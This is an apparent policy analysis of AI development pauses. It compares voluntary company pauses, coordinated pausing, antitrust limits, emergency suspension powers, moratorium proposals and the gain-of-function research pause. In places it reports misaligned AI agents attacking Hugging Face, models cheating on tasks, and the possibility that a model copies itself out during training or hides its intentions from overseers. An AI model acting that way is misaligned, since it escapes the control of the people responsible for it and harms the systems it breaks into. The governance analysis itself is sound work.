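| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Training in other environments | Several weeks for most | Mostly over by 31 August |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Existing products | No published end date | Apparently continuing |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | Safety and security work | At least six weeks | Continuing until January at the earliest |

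Nearly all of these dates and descriptions come from the companies. METR agreed in October to evaluate Anthropic's models and safety practices, so it may be able to check some of the later claims. But an evaluator can confirm that training has stopped only if it can see what the company's computers are doing. A pause in releases is easier to check, because customers notice when a new model appears.

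### How often anyone stops a harmful system

The 2026 pauses drew attention partly because stopping an AI system is unusual. Perez found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, which leaves roughly 240 in which somebody did. Someone other than the developer can also act, as Hugging Face did when it stopped the July attack.

Two language models from different laboratories classified the incidents independently. They followed a protocol that Perez had fixed in advance, which made it harder to adjust the categories to suit a conclusion. But models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove that a classification is right.

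The most important cases for judging voluntary pauses are those where a system could have been stopped but was not. When the obstacle was legal or institutional, somebody probably had the technical means to stop the system but did not use them, and nobody had the authority to require it. This is evidence against relying on companies alone, though some may not have known about the harm in time. When the obstacle was technical, as it usually was for agents, an official order might have achieved no more than a company's own decision.

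The study behind the 80% figure may undercount voluntary stops, because public records of incidents leave out problems that developers fix before they cause harm. Anthropic's three discarded days of training would probably never have appeared in such a record if the company had not described them. Some harms are also over before anyone can react, such as a single false answer that someone acts on immediately. Deciding whether someone could have stopped a system requires a guess about events that never happened. The 80% figure therefore does not mean that companies fail to stop four dangerous systems out of five, and the study provides little evidence of how often a frontier developer halts a release.

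### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Companies can make their pauses more reliable by committing to them in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early policies from three developers set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. The policies also allowed for revision as the developers learned more.

Anthropic had pledged to pause the development of more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported at the time.

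A serious argument for this change is that a careful developer that stops while less careful ones continue may lose its influence over the industry without making anyone safer. An unconditional pledge would require it to stop even then. But a developer is most tempted to cut corners when a rival is close behind, and that is when the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise. Anthropic also decides whether its own lead is significant.

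The February revision removed a fixed promise that outsiders could hold Anthropic to, but it did not prevent the company from pausing later in the year. The November delay depended on the judgement of Anthropic's managers, who could have decided differently without breaking any rule. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff*, reports Amodei's view that six weeks is a substantial delay when only a few months often separate the leading American companies. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it.

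### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to reduce the cost of stopping alone in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. Their scheme starts with tests for dangerous capabilities:

1. Developers have their frontier models tested.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
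3. The other developers are told about the result, and they pause related work.
4. The developers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

The third step matters most, because it means a developer that reports a failed test no longer gives its rivals a head start. If the leading American developers all stopped for six weeks, their positions relative to one another would stay roughly the same. They would lose ground to Chinese developers, but Amodei estimates the American lead at six to 12 months, so the pause would use up about an eighth to a quarter of it.

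Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. In the first, pausing is entirely voluntary and developers face only public pressure to take part. This is close to what happened in 2026. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents, and both companies stopped some work. But they had no common test whose failure would trigger a pause. They paused different activities on different dates and disagreed publicly about whether a pause was necessary.

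The second version is an agreement among developers to pause under set conditions. A contract could specify the tests, the length of the first pause and a penalty for leaving early. In the third, developers hire the same auditor and agree to stop if any of their models fails its tests. Sharing an auditor makes it harder for a company to pass by choosing an easy test, and the auditor can warn the others without revealing how the failed model works. But the auditor depends on the developers for its income, and a defective test would affect them all.

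In the fourth version, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities. This resembles an emergency suspension with an automatic trigger. However, it would also stop development, and officials would not have to wait for an incident. Only this version binds developers that don't want to join.

In all four versions, if one failed test stops everybody, a developer has a reason to test its models less thoroughly, and its competitors have a reason to hope that it does. The scheme also needs a good definition of "related" work. A model that can design a pathogen may justify halting rival models with similar training in biology, but not halting a new transcription tool.

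### The antitrust problem

When AI companies agree to pause releases, they are competitors agreeing to withhold products for a time. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts rule against the most obvious violations, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits, and judge other agreements by weighing their effects on competition.

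Safety is not a complete defence to an antitrust claim against a joint pause. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a private group could not overrule it. AI developers that defended a joint pause by saying that racing one another is dangerous would be making much the same argument. They would have a stronger defence if they agreed on a narrow safety standard, applied it openly and let each company release its model as soon as it met the standard.

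Antitrust authorities have good reason to be suspicious of joint pauses. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of delaying the installation of pollution controls through an agreement to share research on them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could misuse a pause in a similar way, for example by starting one just as a smaller rival was about to release a better model.

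A company that pauses on its own takes the least legal risk, since it may decide for itself not to sell something. The risk rises if executives at different companies discuss their plans first, because a court may infer an agreement from what they said and did. Using a common auditor does not remove this risk if each developer joins on the understanding that the others will pause too. Developers can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer would not prevent a private lawsuit.

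A federal law requiring the pause would largely solve the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying Congress instead of agreeing among themselves. Congress could also exempt a specific kind of safety agreement from antitrust law. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordination, but developers cannot ensure on their own that such a mechanism is lawful.

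### What an official power would add

A company can act much faster than a government if it chooses to. Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, staff receive an urgent alert if an agent seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The Commerce Department took about a day to act on Amazon's warning about Fable 5, which was quick for a government.

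Developers can also act on evidence too weak to justify a government order. No official could reasonably have halted Mythos Preview's training because of some odd notes to a reviewer, or forced Anthropic to postpone its next model when no incident had occurred. A mistaken voluntary pause also does less damage to the rule of law than a mistaken order, because the government has not used its power without good grounds.

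Companies know more than officials do, but they can still overlook problems. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. OpenAI had not monitored all the internal work in which models used tools, and it failed to act on signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face attack. A government power to halt releases would not have corrected these mistakes by itself, because officials would have had to learn about them first.

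The company that decides whether to pause also bears the cost. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's measures had caused "costly delays". The company had gone public on 19 November, reaching a value of $2 trillion on its first day before falling to around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. Anthropic announced a release pause less than two weeks later, which suggests that pressure from investors does not always prevent one. But that pressure will grow if the pause lasts and a competitor releases a better model.

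Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough. In the same essay he proposed letting regulators block commercial releases, and internal training or deployment, if the risks were unacceptable. This would go beyond the draft bill Anthropic had circulated, which concerned releases. Perez similarly says of the industry's calls to slow down that some systems will fail however fast development goes, and that somebody will need the authority to stop them.

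The case for an official power is therefore strongest when a developer refuses to stop, fails to notice a danger or wants to resume too early. If a developer has already stopped, an authority may not need to order a full suspension. It could instead make the company's promise binding, as the European Commission did with TikTok. It could require the developer to state what it had paused and why, name the evidence it would need before resuming, and give a few days' notice. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to submit the results of its security tests before restarting on 1 October, instead of describing them to the public on 23 October.

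## How suspension differs from proposed moratoriums on frontier AI

Making one company's pause binding would leave every other developer free to continue. Since 2023, researchers, public figures and some AI executives have called for stopping or slowing frontier development across the industry, without waiting for a particular model to cause an emergency. Three of the best-known proposals are moratoriums, and two later ones, from people inside AI companies, ask for slower progress or the means to slow it.

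### From a six-month pause to an international halt

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The first 1,100 or so signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023).

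The signatories wanted to stop training, so a laboratory that had already finished a more powerful model could still have released it. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the pause would not affect products already on the market or most AI research. It said there that the limit applied to models "larger" than GPT-4, whereas the letter's wording was "more powerful". OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, so a competitor could not have known exactly where the limit was. No leading developer announced a pause in response to the letter.

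In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported doing so. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The newsletter called the proposal a moratorium, while a signatory writing in Asia Times called it a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. It is a moratorium in the sense used here because the prohibition could end.

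The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, goes further: it would temporarily pause advanced development and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which gives the bill little chance in the Republican Congress. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers any AI that outperforms people "across most domains" or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Some people would argue that the best models of 2026 already meet the first criterion.

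The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 basic calculations (FLOP). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

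The proposed ban would cover training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It would prohibit training new models on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Anyone can already download those two models, and people could keep using existing AI. The ban would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

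MIRI's researchers propose enforcing the limit by tracking the specialised chips that AI training requires. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Running at half its top speed, a 16-chip cluster would take roughly two to four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, depending on the numerical precision of the calculations. Better algorithms could still produce more capable models from the same amount of computing, so members would also restrict some AI research.

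### Requests to slow down

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, according to the text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause.

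A person could sign without believing that governments should ever use these tools. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, which may be why so many employees could agree on it. OpenAI and Anthropic also posted messages of support, according to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, an analysis by Fist and Khan, researchers at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

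In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, but that this "does not mean halting model training" (Amodei, 2026). He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with their governments' support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

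Amodei said he changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In November, Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). But one of his proposals could have much the same effect. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He did not specify the thresholds. If regulators set them low and safety research went badly, frontier development could stop for years. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg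 Brockman responded by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). These limits would also be a kind of moratorium if there were a way to measure how far AI had surpassed human intelligence.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What stops | Trigger | Duration | Lifting condition | Verification | International reach |
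|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency suspension | New releases | An incident or imminent danger | Temporary, ideally weeks | A repair, or the end of a time limit | Easy, because customers notice a release | One government's jurisdiction |
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training above GPT-4's level | None | At least six months | None beyond the minimum period | Required, but with no method | All laboratories |
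| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | None | Open-ended | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | No method | Worldwide |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and some research | None | Possibly decades | Superintelligence can be developed safely | Chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers | Worldwide, led by the US and China |
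| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | None | None | None | Tools still to be developed | International |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Nothing outright; progress slows | None | No fixed period | Developers have made their models safe enough | Evaluators inside each company | Democracies first, then others |

The biggest practical difference is the stage of development each measure applies to. A suspension stops new releases but allows training and internal use, whereas MIRI's proposed treaty would let a developer offer its existing models to any number of customers but not train a better one. Both measures could therefore apply to the same company at the same time without overlapping.

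Training is also much harder to observe than release. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run or will see when the run starts. A treaty between rival governments could not rely on announcements that outsiders cannot check, so MIRI's plan needs inspectors in data centres and Amodei's needs evaluators in offices.

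A suspension can also be useful in a single country if the faulty model is made or sold there, whereas a moratorium achieves little unless almost every country with enough chips takes part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint US–Chinese halt without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years.

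### The argument that suspension comes too late

Advocates of a moratorium point to dangers that arise before a model is released. The Hugging Face attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. A more capable model might copy itself to outside computers during training or testing, and suspending its release would then accomplish nothing. A model that helps design its successors could also become much more dangerous between safety tests.

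A suspension also depends on learning from incidents, and Scher and colleagues argue that this method fails for superintelligence. A model's behaviour emerges from training rather than being written line by line by engineers, and nobody can reliably predict how the model will act in unfamiliar situations. Developers have not yet prevented today's models from cheating on tasks or being jailbroken. The researchers expect harder problems to appear only when models are so capable that people could not recover from a failure, so there might be no chance to learn from the first clear incident.

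Some people who are building these systems share part of this concern. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). (Alignment means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend.)

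Supporters of suspension can reply that the emergency power need not be so narrow. Legislators could let officials act on near misses and dangerous test results, and add a shutdown power that covers training and internal use, as California's agencies recommended in November. The events of 2026 also support them to some extent, because AI agents that were still too weak to do great harm broke into real companies' computers, providing the early warnings that a suspension needs.

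This reply works only if warnings keep coming and officials act on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of an irreversible catastrophe. If half of the ways it could happen give a clear warning, and officials act in time on half of those warnings, emergency powers cut that chance by a quarter, to 7.5%. A moratorium with a 60% chance of holding until researchers have halved the danger would cut it by 30%, to 7%, which is slightly better. But if 80% of the ways it could happen gave a warning, emergency powers would cut the chance to 6% and would be the better choice.

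Nobody knows what share of AI dangers would give a useful warning, and people's guesses about it explain much of the disagreement. People who expect AI to fail in small, visible ways first tend to trust suspension. MIRI's researchers expect a capable model to hide its intentions until nobody can stop it, so in their view the share is close to zero.

### The argument against a moratorium

A moratorium stops developers out of a general fear about where their work may lead, even if they have done nothing wrong. They have no particular fault to fix, unlike a developer whose release officials have suspended. The people who lose most may be those who would have benefited from a better model, such as patients waiting for a drug it might have helped discover. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean forgoing useful capabilities, hurting industry and financial markets, and giving up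 the American lead in AI.

They reply that the fault is already known and that every developer shares it, since no one can show that a superintelligent system would be safe. In their view, even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and governments impose strict rules on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. This is a good answer for superintelligence but a weaker reason to ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP, because many models above that level have been in use for years without coming close to causing a catastrophe. The researchers defend the low limit as a precaution because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous.

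Compliance with a moratorium is also hard to check. Large clusters use a lot of electricity and their chips come from a few suppliers, so a determined coalition could probably find most of them. Research is much easier to hide. A few people can devise a new algorithm without a data centre, and MIRI's plan relies on interviews and whistleblowers to catch them. MIRI concedes that better development methods could make the treaty less effective, so the plan becomes less workable the longer governments wait.

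Amodei prefers limits on capability, which would still apply if a better algorithm made a small training run dangerous, while a compute limit could miss such a run. However, officials can measure a model's capabilities only after some training has taken place, whereas a compute limit can stop a run before it starts.

Critics of a moratorium also ask when it would end. The 2023 letter proposed a minimum length for the pause but no test that developers had to pass before resuming. The 2025 statement sets conditions for ending its prohibition, but nobody has said who would decide whether scientists agreed, or how much public support would be enough. Scientists may never reach a consensus about a system that nobody is allowed to build. Chipmakers would also keep improving their products during the halt unless they were restricted too. When it ended, developers could use the accumulated chips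 to make a sudden jump in capability, which might be more dangerous than steady progress.

Advocates of a moratorium can answer that its end date is uncertain because no one knows when, or whether, the technology will be made safe. A fixed date would let developers resume even if it were still unsafe. Advocates can also point out that suspensions do not always have a defined end, since the US order against Anthropic applied "until further notice".

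The value of a moratorium depends heavily on what people would do with the time. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models were then too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are very informative, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

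That argument could support a moratorium better than Amodei allows. If today's models are so useful to study, researchers could learn from them while nobody trained anything stronger. He would presumably answer that researchers eventually need more capable models to find the next set of problems, and that China might build those models first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on the November essay, thezvi asks Amodei to separate these two points by saying whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. If so, his disagreement with MIRI is mostly about diplomacy, and if not, they disagree about whether anyone can build superintelligence safely.

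### Objections to both

President Trump rejects a general slowdown. According to Common Dreams, he told the United Nations in September, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." His main reason is competition. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that China dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese industry.

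Fear of losing to China is a much stronger objection to a moratorium than to a short suspension. If the American lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues assume, a complete stop of 18 days would use up about a tenth of it. A suspension of releases would use up less, because developers could continue training. Some people doubt that China would overtake the United States even during a longer pause. *America First*, in the newsletter mtslive, argues that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore slow down without a deal.

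Other critics distrust the people who would hold the power. A government that can stop a model over a jailbreak can also threaten to do so to win concessions, as the Commerce Department did in June, and a treaty organisation with inspectors in every large data centre would have far more power. MIRI's researchers admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian control, although they think the current race creates more. Strict limits on what officials may demand would reduce the problem more for a suspension than for a moratorium, which cannot work without extensive surveillance of chips.

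Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would in effect be a voluntary suspension of releases without an emergency. It would need no surveillance and would be the easiest of these measures to check, but the most capable models would build up inside a few companies, where outsiders know least about them. Customers and defenders would then have less time to adapt when the models were released.

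Fist and Khan take a position between the two sides. They think the United States should prepare for a slowdown now, using measures that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. Much of this preparation would be useful for either a moratorium or a suspension. For example, a government that could tell what a cluster of chips was doing could enforce a decades-long treaty or check that one company had paused a training run for two weeks.

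### The pause on gain-of-function research

An emergency halt can turn into a moratorium if officials extend it from a particular fault to a whole field and keep it in place until they agree on new rules. This happened in the United States with gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities so they can learn how it might become more dangerous.

In 2011, two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as humans do. Critics feared that such a virus might escape and start a pandemic. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to stop this work for 60 days while the public and governments discussed it. The pause lasted about a year.

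The government acted after a series of laboratory accidents in 2014. In June, dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The CDC also disclosed that it had accidentally sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1.

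On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause in new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more likely to spread among mammals through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. None of that summer's laboratory accidents had involved a gain-of-function experiment. The accidents showed that even leading laboratories made careless mistakes, which was a reason to worry about the riskiest research, but they revealed no specific fault in that research for officials to fix.

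Officials therefore made a new policy the condition for lifting the pause. A federal advisory board and the National Academies held meetings, and a contractor wrote an assessment of the risks and benefits of more than 1,000 pages. The board made its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after more than three years. That day the health department replaced it with a form of pre-release approval, a framework under which a panel would review proposed experiments before the department funded them.

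The pause narrowed while it was in force. Francis Collins, the NIH director, later said that it initially covered 21 projects and that the agency exempted 10 of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Some of the work turned out to be needed to develop treatments or track outbreaks. An AI moratorium might need similar exemptions, for instance to train a model that detects attacks by other models.

The scope of the pause was disputed too. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether it covered a project on bat coronaviruses by the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. They decided that it did not, because they did not expect the altered viruses to be more dangerous to people, but told the researchers to stop if a virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. To make this decision, the staff had to predict the result of an experiment. Officials would face the same difficulty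 if they had to decide in advance whether a training run would produce a dangerous model.

Critics disagreed about what the pause had achieved. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the advisory board, feared it had delayed vital research, though he thought closer scrutiny could make laboratories safer. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had campaigned against the experiments, called the new review panel a small step forward. He still saw no convincing public health reason for the work, which he thought had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic. In 2019 journalists revealed that the panel had approved two of the disputed bird flu projects without announcing it. Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, complained that the public could not see the panel's reasons.

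The pause gave the government time to write rules, but it did not settle whether the research was worth the risk. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a new policy.

If officials promised to lift an AI suspension once "adequate safety standards" existed, each delay in writing the standards would prolong the suspension. If an incident shows that a whole field needs new rules, legislators can debate them separately and decide openly whether they want a moratorium in the meantime.
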